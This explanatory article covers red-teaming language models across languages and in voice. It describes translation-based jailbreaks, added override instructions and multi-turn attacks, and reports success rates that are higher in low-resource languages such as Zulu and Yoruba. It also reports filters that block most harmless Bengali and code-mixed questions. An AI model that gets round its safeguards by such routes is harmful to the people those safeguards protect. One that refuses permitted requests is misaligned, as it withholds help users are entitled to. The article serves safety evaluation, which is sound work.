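# Red-teaming AI systems across languages and in voice conversations

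## What does it mean to red-team an AI system in many languages?

Red teaming an AI system means trying to make it behave in harmful or forbidden ways, in order to find its weaknesses. The idea comes from the military and cybersecurity. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it mostly means sending requests the model should refuse and checking how it responds. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives "structured testing" for flaws and vulnerabilities as a working definition, and notes that the field has no consensus on the scope of such tests or how to assess them.

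Multilingual red teaming repeats the exercise in other languages, such as Yoruba, Hindi or Italian. Models learn to decline harmful requests mainly from English data, so they may not decline the same request in another language or in speech.

### One request, from tester to percentage

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They put together 400 English prompts, 100 for each of four harms: hate and abuse, dangerous or illegal instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. Of these prompts, 172 came from older English collections and the rest were new.

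One request, for example, asked for election disinformation. The researchers adapted it from a generic English item to fit Nigerian politics. A native-speaking linguist corrected a Google Translate draft of the Yoruba version, and a native speaker translated the Pidgin version without software. The request stated its harmful purpose openly, with no role-play to disguise it. Each model received it once, with no earlier conversation. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that others could reproduce the answer.

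A model may refuse a harmful request, comply with it, or misunderstand it and produce something harmless by accident. The accidental harmless answer is easy to mistake for good behaviour, but a response is a refusal only if the model understands the request and declines it.

Next comes the grading. A keyword search flagged likely refusals and people confirmed them. Two native speakers per language then marked each answer yes or no on three points: whether it was harmful, whether it was helpful, and whether the model had understood. Written rules fixed what "harmful" meant for each category. An answer on politics counted if it fabricated statements by real politicians, an answer on dangerous acts if it gave steps that someone could follow. Where the two graders disagreed, a third person decided. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

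κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agreed and Pₑ the share on which they would have agreed by chance. They required at least 0.60 and got between 0.64 and 1.00. Many other teams hand this work to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Anyanwu and colleagues did not trust one in Yoruba or Pidgin.

The labels then become rates:

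- refusal rate = refused answers / all answers
- attack success rate = harmful answers / all answers
- harmful content rate = harmful answers / (all answers − refused answers)

The English results for GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, work out to about 56 refusals and 22 harmful answers in a graded sample of about 120, an attack success rate of 0.18. About a third of the answers that were not refusals were harmful (0.34), so the two measures can give quite different impressions of the same model. In Yoruba, its attack success rate was 0.41. The cross-lingual safety gap is the difference between the Yoruba and English rates, +0.23.

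The rates come from a 30% sample of the responses, and with 120 answers, a rate near 0.4 has a sampling error of roughly nine percentage points either way. A gap of 0.23 is too large to put down to sampling error, but a gap of 0.05 would not be. The figure also describes an old model, since GPT-4o Mini dates from 2024.

An attack success rate also depends on how many tries the tester allows. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if a prompt succeeds with probability p on one try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on one try therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. One published comparison allowed one attack method 392 answers per prompt and its rival a single answer, then reported success rates of 0.89 for the first and 0.31 for the second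 as comparable, although they measured different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model with a reputation for caution, 160 prompts without any attack technique. They ran each prompt fifty times, with the model set to give very random answers. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier study found 31% with one try, but it used a different judge. Some of the prompts were hardly harmful; one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Results in two languages are therefore comparable only when the prompts, the number of tries and the grading standard match.

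### People, fixed lists and automated attackers

The Nigerian test used a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed way of grading the answers. Anyone can run it on any model and compare the results. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) presents another benchmark, RedVox, built from harmful requests that volunteers read aloud in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. Because its prompts are fixed, a benchmark can reveal only the failures that its writers thought to look for.

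In open-ended human red teaming, testers converse with the system and pursue whatever looks promising, sometimes over many turns. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found very different ideas of what the job is. In 2022, Anthropic told its testers to "make the AI behave badly", while other exercises named one area of risk and divided it into subcategories. Engagements ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Such work mainly produces examples. A Yoruba speaker who coaxes one dangerous answer out of a model has proved that it can happen and learned something about how, but cannot say how often it would happen to others.

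In automated red teaming, a model writes an attack prompt, receives the target's answer and often a score, and revises the prompt. This is easy to repeat thousands of times, which explains the figure of 190. People still steer the attacking model through the instructions they write. Feffer and colleagues took instructions from five real exercises, rewrote them into 45 versions, and gave each version to the same attacking model, which produced 22,500 attacks on five targets. Instructions that named the risk either very broadly or very precisely drew more harmful answers than those in between. Instructions with worked examples had higher success rates, and those with explicit definitions of harm had lower ones. A reader who sees only the final success rate cannot tell how much of it came from the wording of the instructions.

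Anyanwu and colleagues point out that, in languages other than English, automated attackers lack the idiom and knowledge of local norms needed for realistic prompts, while few human testers are qualified in Yoruba or Pidgin. So automated red-teaming, the method that scales best, is least dependable in the languages where a shortage of testers makes it most necessary.

### The model and the product around it

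Most people use AI models only through products, in which other software monitors what goes in and what comes out. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety document from 2024, describes safeguards at both the model and system levels.

When reading a red-teaming result, it matters whether the testers attacked the model alone or the finished product. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the voice models now in ChatGPT, reports that internal and external red teamers "across languages" attacked the models without system-level mitigations, to test the effect of safety training on the models themselves. In the finished product, filters check the user's speech and the model's reply during the conversation. When they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the model elsewhere, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation.

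A filter may therefore stop a model's harmful answer before it reaches a user, but it may not work equally well in every language. Filters have to recognise harmful content, and Anyanwu and colleagues report that existing harm classifiers perform substantially worse on African languages than on English. They ran their six models through programming interfaces or as downloaded copies, so the rates they found reflect the models more than any consumer app.

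### High-resource and low-resource languages

Here, a low-resource language means one with little digital text or speech for training and testing AI systems, however many people speak it. Researchers do not agree on a definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examines 150 papers and finds four considerations mixed together: social and political conditions, people and devices, existing data and tools, and how much say a community has in the technology built for its language. Lack of data is the most common criterion.

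A widely used scheme from 2020 sorts languages by how much text exists and how much of it carries human labels. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) condenses that scheme into three levels:

| Level | Share of the world's languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | about 1.5% | about 4.7 billion | Mandarin, Modern Standard Arabic, Italian, Hindi |
| Middle | about 4.5% | about 1.8 billion | Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew |
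| Low | about 94% | about 1.2 billion | Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani |

Italian ranks a level above Bengali, even though Bengali has hundreds of millions of speakers. The boundaries between levels also vary by source. Hindi is high-resource in this table and medium-resource in *Lost in Translation* (2023), although both rely on the same 2020 scheme.

A language can have many speakers but little suitable training data. Yoruba has more than forty million speakers, in south-western Nigeria, Benin, Togo and a large diaspora. *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (Túbòsún, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Yoruba text in the standard multilingual collections is overwhelmingly Bible translation and Jehovah's Witness material, and that models trained on it handle scripture fluently but contemporary speech poorly. *YoNER* (2026) describes an effort to gather Yoruba text for training a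 language model from web pages, news sites and Wikipedia. This yielded only about 347 megabytes, 11 of them from Wikipedia, so the researchers machine-translated over a gigabyte of English text to get more.

A test in Yoruba covers only some of what Yoruba speakers say and write, partly because the language has regional dialects. Túbòsún and colleagues, for example, collected 24,905 sentences in the Standard Yoruba of Nigerian broadcasting and none in the varieties of Benin and Togo.

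Writing systems cause more mechanical problems. Yoruba is normally written in Latin letters, with marks above them for tone and dots below some of them, so the surname Buhari is carefully spelled Bùhárí. Most people leave the marks out online because they are hard to type on their keyboards. A computer treats the two spellings as different strings of characters. Even words that look identical can be encoded differently, and more than 60% of the lines in the corpus had inconsistent encodings until its makers cleaned them up. A linguist's carefully marked test prompt may therefore differ from what a user in Ibadan types into a phone.

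Speakers also code-switch, mixing two or more languages in one utterance, as when they begin a sentence in Yoruba and finish it in English. The corpus deliberately prevents this by replacing foreign names with Yoruba ones (the northern Nigerian city of Kaduna became Oyo), so that volunteers reading aloud would not slip into English pronunciation. That is sensible for building a speech recogniser, but it removes a habit that safety testers would want to include. Nigerian Pidgin is a separate case because, although it grew out of such mixing, it is a creole, a language in its own right.

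### Two designs of voice assistant

The older design for voice assistants chains several models together. In the original ChatGPT Voice, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), one model transcribed the user's speech, a text model wrote a reply, and a third model converted the reply to speech. The text model receives only the transcript, which sometimes contains errors. In an example from Billa's *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), "mountie" was transcribed as "Amante", which removed the clue that a question was about Canada. The transcript also loses most paralinguistic cues, which are the information a voice carries beyond its words, such as tone, age, accent or distress. *Ti-Audio* (2026), which presents a speech model for several Tibetan dialects, gives both problems as reasons for abandoning the chain.

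The newer design is the speech model, which takes in audio without a separate transcription step and may also answer in audio. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way, though it had to wait for the user to stop talking. GPT-Live, released in July 2026, takes in audio while it speaks and passes harder questions to a text model in the background, so a single conversation can depend on the safety training of two models. Other systems mix the two designs. In one version of *FireRedChat* (2025), a model processes the audio directly and a separate synthesiser produces the speech.

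A speech model can in principle perceive that a caller is a child, or is crying. Whether it makes use of this is another matter. Billa measures the possible advantage as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

where I(A; Y) is how much the audio tells about the correct answer and I(T; Y) how much the transcript tells. For the topic of a news story the difference is close to zero. For sarcasm or emotion it should be large. Billa then compared speech models with chains built around the same text models. On news topics, one speech model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its chain: when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 96% of the time. More surprising is the result for recognising emotion in dialogue from the television series *Friends*. A transcription chain scored 51.8%, three openly available speech models between 30.2% and 43.6%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 51.9%. These are older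 systems than GPT-Live, and the result may not hold for current ones. It does mean that a tester cannot infer from the design alone what a model picks up from a voice.

Typed prompts are a fair test of the text model inside a chain, as long as they include transcription errors. A speech model needs audio tests, because a sentence spoken by a child is a different input from the same sentence spoken by an adult. OpenAI's red teamers tried child-like voices on GPT-Live. They also tested impersonation and emotional reliance, which is a user's harmful dependence on the system for emotional support.

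That last category concerns affective content, which expresses, responds to or arouses emotion through words or tone of voice. If someone sobs while saying "I'm fine", a transcript keeps only the words, so part of the affective content of a spoken conversation exists only in the recording.

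## How much safety testing is done outside English?

Most published safety research on language models covers only English, and the imbalance has grown. No complete count of safety testing exists because companies don't have to publish their tests, so reviewers count public research papers, developers' reports and test datasets.

### Papers and company reports

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed papers from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly body for language technology. They collected papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and labelled nearly 300 by hand, by topic and language. They dropped the 28% or so that weren't about the safety of language models, and sorted the rest into papers on English only, on one other language, and on two or more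 languages.

Papers on English alone outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Work on other languages grew too, but most of the growth was in English. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% did not name the language they studied, while every paper on another language did.

Other languages mostly appear in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, which covers about thirty languages. Such a paper can report a score for Afrikaans but has little room to discuss how Afrikaans speakers insult or threaten each other. The imbalance toward English was especially large in work on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer what it should refuse. Papers on a single non-English language were also 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear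 at workshops, which are easier to get into than the main conferences.

The method could understate or overstate the imbalance. Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they considered them more linguistically diverse than the general machine-learning conferences, so the imbalance elsewhere is probably worse. But their keyword search would miss a paper on Amharic hate speech if its abstract never used the word "safety", and much of the African work is about hate speech. The keywords alone seem unlikely to produce a tenfold difference.

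*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier catalogue of open safety datasets, 78.5% of which were in English only.

Yong and colleagues also looked for system reports on the top-ranking models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote for the better answer. They found reports for 24 models. Of these, 20 had wide multilingual support, but only 5 had reports that described safety training and red teaming in several languages. The count dates from May 2025, several generations of models ago, so it is better evidence of practice then than now. Developers may also test without reporting it. Published results may cover few languages. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives red-teaming results for eight, and other developers have since adapted the model to Indonesian, which was not among them.

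### Which languages and regions get tested

Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025. The datasets in those studies cover 111 languages but focus mostly on a few. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear in one each. The reviewers said they left out papers on a single language, so they probably undercounted such work, although their totals still include ten single-language datasets.

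They also sorted the datasets by the full, six-class version of the 2020 scheme described earlier. Nearly 90% of the datasets include a language from the best-resourced class, and 7.7% include one from the least-resourced class. These figures overstate coverage, because a dataset counts even if it includes only one language from the class. Indo-European languages appear in 84.6% of the datasets, Niger-Congo languages such as Yoruba and Swahili in about a fifth, and Dravidian languages such as Tamil and Telugu in less than 11%.

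Only 30% of the datasets were clearly described as containing adversarial prompts, meaning prompts built to get around a model's defences. The rest may also contain some, but a large part of safety testing outside English seems to consist of plain harmful requests or offensive text rather than determined attacks.

The shortage is easiest to see for African languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records. Two of the team also worked on the Nigerian test described earlier. The review names five regional benchmarks for South-East Asia, two for the languages of India and its neighbours, one for Kazakh and Russian, and three for the whole of Africa. One of the African benchmarks, Uhura, mostly covers science questions and truthfulness.

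The reviewers' count of three benchmarks for Africa is too low. It omits AfriHate, a hate-speech collection in 15 African languages, and TukaBench, a set of jailbreak prompts from 2026. Adding them would give Africa five benchmarks, the same number as South-East Asia, which has far fewer languages. The reviewers searched only for studies written in English, so they may have missed others.

A lack of qualified speakers does not explain why so few safety tests target low-resource languages. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and 10 for general abilities such as reasoning or answering questions. Low-resource languages were the main target of 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks but only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the reviewers picked the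 ability benchmarks as examples of method, but it shows that people are building tests in these languages. One of the ability benchmarks, AfroBench, covers 64 African languages.

The money and organisation for safety testing outside English are hard to find. AfriHate needed more than twenty institutions and a grant from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets. Singapore, where the government has invested in AI safety, has produced two benchmarks that treat language mixing as normal speech. Mustafa and Wu found nothing comparable for South Asia or West Africa, where people mix languages just as much.

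### Four meanings of "covered"

A developer who says that its safety tests cover Swahili could mean any of four things:

- Some test prompts exist in Swahili.
- Native speakers have checked them.
- They address harms that matter in places such as Kenya and Tanzania.
- The developer has published the Swahili results separately.

Mustafa and Wu gave every benchmark 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine dimensions. Doing well on one dimension doesn't guarantee doing well on the others, and their published scores can be used to count how many benchmarks meet each one. Three dimensions concern language: whether the data originated in the language, whether dialects and code-switching are included, and whether the makers dealt with the scarcity of text. Three concern culture: adaptation to the place, local categories of harm, and the involvement of native speakers. The last three concern use: results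 by language, readiness for real deployment, and over-refusal (declining harmless requests).

Two of the 27 safety benchmarks are in English only. For the other 25, the scores work out as follows.

| Meaning of "covered" | Benchmarks that qualify, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Prompts or texts exist in a language other than English | 25 |
| Native speakers checked the material | 17, of which 2 involved them throughout |
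| The harm categories are local | 7, plus 7 that adapted Western categories |
| Results appear by language | 19 in full and 1 in part; the other 5 have only one language |

Most benchmark makers publish results by language, but far fewer design their tests around local harms. IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesia, has seven categories specific to the country, including regional separatism and misreadings of Pancasila, the state philosophy. None of the seven appears in the widely used Western lists of harms, so a developer who translates a Western test into Indonesian will not learn how its model handles them.

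Results by language are of limited use if few languages were tested. DuoGuard's developers claim that their filter for harmful content supports 29 languages, but they evaluated it in four, all high-resource. It still gets full marks on this dimension. Averages can also hide large differences between languages. Yong and colleagues recalculated published harmlessness scores for Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, and found an average of 69.3 out of 100 across ten languages but a score of 18.4 in Bengali. Filters can be just as uneven. RabakBench, one of the Singapore benchmarks, includes a test of the WildGuard filter. The test uses F1, a score that combines how much harmful content a filter catches with how often the content it flags is harmful. WildGuard scored 78.9% on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.3% on Tamil, though both are part of everyday conversation in Singapore.

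Only six benchmarks meet all four meanings, if "local" requires categories derived locally. Two are for Singapore and the others are for Indonesia, Bengali, Chinese and African languages. The African one, AfriHate, consists of labelled social-media posts. A developer can use it to test a hate-speech filter, but it contains no requests to put to a chatbot.

Dialects and code-switching had the lowest average score, 0.44 out of 2, and 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks scored zero on it. Most benchmarks therefore test the standard written language and miss the way many people type. Only five measured over-refusal systematically. One of those, a code-switching benchmark called CSRT, tested filters that block unusually worded text, on the theory that attacks look unusual. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages. Counting only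 harmful answers would have made these filters look very safe.

Speech is almost absent from the 37 benchmarks, 34 of which contain only text. The main safety-related exception is MuTox, a dataset for detecting toxic speech in 30 languages.

The individual scores are rough. Mustafa graded all 37 benchmarks, and Wu then regraded 12 without seeing the first scores. They agreed exactly on 51% of the scores and within one point on 92%, with a weighted kappa of 0.43. Agreement was good on local harms (0.71) but poor on native data and dialects (0.21 each). They then refined the definitions and revised the scores, but did not repeat the blind check. At least one score looks doubtful. CultureGuard, a dataset in nine languages, scored zero on native-speaker involvement, but Lemofouet and colleagues describe native speakers validating it. Errors of this size should not change the broad pattern, but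 they could shift each count in the table by a few.

### Following one language through the datasets

These reviews score whole benchmarks. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) instead examines one language's share of each dataset, called a slice. The researchers chose Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria and Niger, as their low-resource language, Swahili as medium-resource and French as high-resource. For each slice, they filled in 31 fields covering who wrote the material, who checked it and whether anyone can download it. They compared the claims in the datasets' papers with what the makers had released.

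Their paper lists 21 named resources but counts only 20 datasets, because one resource is a new test of existing Swahili prompts and involved no new data collection. Several datasets include more than one of the three languages. Counting each language in a dataset separately gives 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

Seven datasets sounds respectable for Hausa. Here is what happens to them on inspection.

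1. **NaijaOffens** has a web page that advertises 17,150 labelled tweets in Nigerian languages, but the folder that should contain them does not exist. Six datasets remain. (Onuoha and colleagues describe this one as dropped and yet include it in their 20, so 19 would be a fairer total.)
2. **AfriSenti** has 22,155 Hausa tweets, but the labels record whether a tweet is positive or negative and do not mark harm. Five remain.
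3. **HOC**, a collection of offensive Hausa posts, is available only on request. It has no stated licence, and its makers never reported its size. Four remain that a developer could simply download.
4. **AfriHate** is the best of these, with 6,644 Hausa tweets and good agreement between the people who labelled them (a kappa of 0.75). But it is the collection of posts described above, useful for testing filters. Three remain for testing a chatbot.
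5. **TukaBench** consists of jailbreak prompts that its makers wrote in English and translated by machine, after which native speakers corrected them. The paper describes 986 prompts for Hausa. The release contains 300.
6. **UbuntuGuard** covers ten African languages with artificial conversations, and with written policies on what a model may say. Experts wrote the starting questions in English, models generated the rest, and a machine translated it.
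7. **LSR** has 14 Hausa prompts by a single author, with no check by another native speaker. All of them are about violence against individuals.

There is no sizeable set of requests that native speakers both wrote in Hausa and checked, although a developer could cite seven datasets for Hausa, each described in a real paper.

UbuntuGuard shows that translation quality can vary between languages within a single project. It used the same English questions, models and translation step for Hausa and Swahili, and had one native speaker of each language check twenty samples. It also scored the translations automatically, with 70 as the lowest acceptable score. The Swahili policies scored 93.3 and the Hausa policies 66.4. The Hausa conversations also scored 93.3, so the problem was in the formal policy documents. UbuntuGuard released the Hausa policies anyway, in a benchmark that presents its ten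 languages as equally covered.

LSR reports the most striking result of the seven, with models refusing roughly 90% of its prompts in English and 40% in Hausa. But it has only 14 prompts, so each one accounts for about seven percentage points, and the size of the gap is very uncertain.

Onuoha and colleagues then asked which of six harms had at least some material written or collected in the language itself: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. Hausa had such material for hate speech and harassment, but it had no self-harm material, even in translation. They consider this the most urgent gap, since people often speak of suicide or sex indirectly, in idioms that a translated English prompt will not contain.

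French and Swahili each had original material in four of the six categories, even though more text exists in French. French had material on self-harm and sexual content but none on misinformation or extremism. Swahili had the reverse, partly because researchers had collected political tweets around a Kenyan election. The material available in a language seems to depend on what local researchers had reason to study as well as on how much text there is.

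The Swahili total is also inflated, because four of the ten Swahili slices draw on one pool of tweets. AfriHate's Swahili part relabels tweets from three earlier collections, including AfriSenti and PolitiKweli, the election dataset. Another project merged much the same collections and reported 101,014 items. A filter's results on these four slices are therefore not independent of each other.

These findings are easier to check than Mustafa and Wu's scores, because anyone can open a release and count what it contains. They may soon be out of date if the makers upload what is missing. The severity ratings are weaker evidence, since one person judged each slice and nobody measured whether raters agreed. The researchers found the datasets by following citations and expect they missed some in Hausa and Swahili. They also thank Mustafa for her guidance, so the audit is not fully independent of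 her review.

One set of Swahili tests fits none of the six categories. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed it to an international exercise in which models carry out tasks with software tools, and testers check whether the models can be drawn into fraud or into leaking private information. Native speakers reviewed the tasks, and Onuoha and colleagues think well of the work. This counts as a national institute testing AI safety in Swahili, but the exercise did not test whether a model refuses a request in Swahili for hate speech or advice on self-harm.

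## Are AI models less safe in other languages?

The belief that AI models are less safe outside English comes largely from two studies published in October 2023. In one, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, researchers at Brown University translated harmful English commands with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They used 520 commands and 12 languages, according to ZDNET's *The safety of OpenAI's GPT-4 gets lost in translation*, and four of the languages were low-resource (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). Fewer than 1% of the commands drew a harmful answer in English, compared with nearly half in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried each low-resource language until one worked would have succeeded with about 79% of the commands.

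The 79% counts a command as successful if an attempt in any of several languages worked, though people often quote it as the rate for a single language. Hmong and Guarani worked less well than Zulu because GPT-4 gave many unclear answers in them. No high- or mid-resource language reached 15%. Low-resource languages had by far the highest success rate on 15 of the 16 topics. The exception was child sexual abuse material, where Thai, a mid-resource language, worked often enough to bring mid-resource languages level with low-resource ones.

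*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers ordinary users as well as attackers. Its benchmark, MultiJail, has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, covering 18 kinds of harm. In the "unintentional" scenario, someone simply asks the question in another language. In the "intentional" scenario, an attacker adds instructions meant to override the model's safety training. With those instructions, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 80.92% of the time and GPT-4 40.71%. Without them, prompts in low-resource languages were still about three times as likely to draw harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). A Bengali speaker who isn't trying to jailbreak a model could therefore get less protection than an English speaker.

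Another team built XSafety, a larger benchmark with about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. They tested four models of the time, and all four were less safe in other languages than in English.

### Translation works less well on newer models

Translating a request is now a much weaker attack. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test of Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard English collection. The comparison excludes requests about copyrighted text, which turned out to measure the model's ability more than its safety. The model gave no unsafe answers to the remaining 75 requests in English. It gave between five and eight in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%).

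The paper compares this 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and says the drop fits with two more years of multilingual safety training. The comparison exaggerates the drop, because the 79% came from a different model and different prompts, and the attacker could choose from several languages. The rate for Zulu alone, nearly 50%, would be a fairer starting point, and 9.3% is still far below it. The English result is also less exact than it looks, since a model with a true failure rate of 4% would get through 75 prompts without a failure about one time in twenty.

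Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* that single requests translated into four African languages mostly failed to draw harmful answers, but that conversations over several turns drew them far more often, including in English.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) covers more recent models. It gives each one a safety score from 0 to 1, first on 670 English prompts and then on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the combined set. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher. Because English makes up a quarter of the combined set, the gap between English and the other three languages is a third larger than these differences, or about 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The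 two perfect scores don't rule out a gap, because harder prompts might reveal one.

The companies that build these models still treat this as a problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on weapons and hacking risks, warns that safety training can be less effective in other languages, particularly in low-resource languages and prompts that mix languages.

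### Counting only prompts that were safe in English

Most of these studies compare an overall rate in English with an overall rate in another language. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, instead measured how often a model that answers a prompt safely in English answers the translated prompt unsafely. Migone tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier account by Migone's employer, Welo Data, appears to describe the same data. It covers over 210,000 answers to prompts in 14 harm categories, translated by commercial machine translation and graded automatically. That would be about 265 prompts for each model in each language. Welo Data sells multilingual data, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

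The rate for a language L is

conditional rate = prompts safe in English but unsafe in L / prompts safe in English.

The models' mean rates ran from 21.9% to 44.4%. These figures are not cross-lingual safety gaps, and an invented example shows the difference. Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts in English and in language L:

| | Unsafe in L | Safe in L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 270 | 630 | 900 |
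| Unsafe in English | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 prompts that were safe in English, 270 were unsafe in L, so the conditional rate is 30%. The attack success rate is 10% in English and 34% in L, a gap of 24 percentage points. The gap is smaller than the conditional rate partly because it subtracts the 30 prompts that were unsafe in English but safe in L. With 270 new failures and 30 improvements, the net increase is 240 failures per 1,000 prompts.

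The conditional rate is useful to a developer who has tested only in English and wants to know how many of the prompts that seemed safe would fail in translation. It can't establish that a model is less safe in L, because it excludes prompts that fail in English but are safe in L, and so can never be negative. A second model might be safe in English on only 500 of the 1,000 prompts and, in L, fail on 150 of those 500 and 250 of the others. Its conditional rate is again 30%, but its attack success rate falls from 50% in English to 40% in L, so by that more common measure it is safer in L.

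Random variation also adds to the conditional rate. If a model gave a harmful answer to every prompt one time in ten, whatever the language, its conditional rate would be about 10% even with no language gap. How much of Migone's rates of 21.9% to 44.4% could come from random variation depends on how often the models fail in English.

Migone then calculated the rates under three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity from the same answers. Nine of the ten models changed rank. This can happen because the scheme determines which prompts are counted. Suppose model A is safe in English on 900 prompts and fails on 270 of them in L, as before, for a rate of 30%. Model B is safe in English on only 600 and fails on 150 of those in L, for a rate of 25%. B looks better, but its 600 are probably the easier prompts, which most models decline. If the comparison includes only the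 580 prompts that both models answer safely in English, A might fail on 116 (20%) and B on 145 (25%). A now looks better, although neither model's answers have changed. The ranking depends too much on the choice of baseline to be a good basis for choosing a model.

For most models, the failures cluster in roughly the same language families. Migone warns that the ordering of language families is confounded with "translation degeneracy", so the families that look most dangerous may partly be those in which the translations broke down. The ordering also varies significantly from model to model, and this variation remained after every control Migone applied. Bad translation is less likely to explain the differences between models, since they presumably all received the same translated prompts.

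### Grading models like exam candidates

An attack success rate doesn't show why a model failed. The prompt may be hard to handle in any language, the model may be generally unsafe in every language, or this particular prompt may cause trouble only in Thai. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) separated these causes with item response theory, a statistical method used in many standardised exams to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. In this Stanford study, the candidates are AI models, the questions are MultiJail prompts, and a safe answer counts as correct.

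The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 prompts (315 in each of ten languages) ten times, producing 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 for unsafe to 5 for a safe refusal, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe.

For one model, one prompt and one language, the probability of a safe answer is

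P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket is the model's ability to stay safe in that language, and the second is the difficulty of the prompt in that language. When the two are equal, the probability is one half. The table explains each term and gives invented values for one prompt, in English and in Swahili.

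| Term | Meaning | Depends on | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | General safety of the model | Model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| δ | How much safer (+) or less safe (−) the model is in this language than in English | Model and language | 0 | −0.2 |
| β | How hard the prompt is to answer safely | Prompt | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| γ | General difficulty of the language | Language | 0 | 0.3 |
| τ | Prompt-specific language effect | Prompt and language | 0 | 1.0 |
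| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe models | Prompt | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In English, ability is 1.0 and difficulty is −1.0. Multiplying the difference of 2.0 by α gives 3.0, and σ(3.0) is about 0.95, so the model gives an unsafe answer about 5% of the time. In Swahili, ability drops to 0.8 and difficulty rises to 0.3. Multiplying the difference of 0.5 by α gives 0.75, and σ(0.75) is about 0.68, so the rate of unsafe answers rises to about 32%. With τ at zero, it would have risen to only about 10%, so most of the increase is specific to this prompt in Swahili. A developer with this result would check the prompt and its translation before retraining the model on Swahili in general.

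Zhang and colleagues call τ the "cross-lingual safety gap", but it can differ from the simple gap between two attack success rates because τ is what remains after accounting for the other terms.

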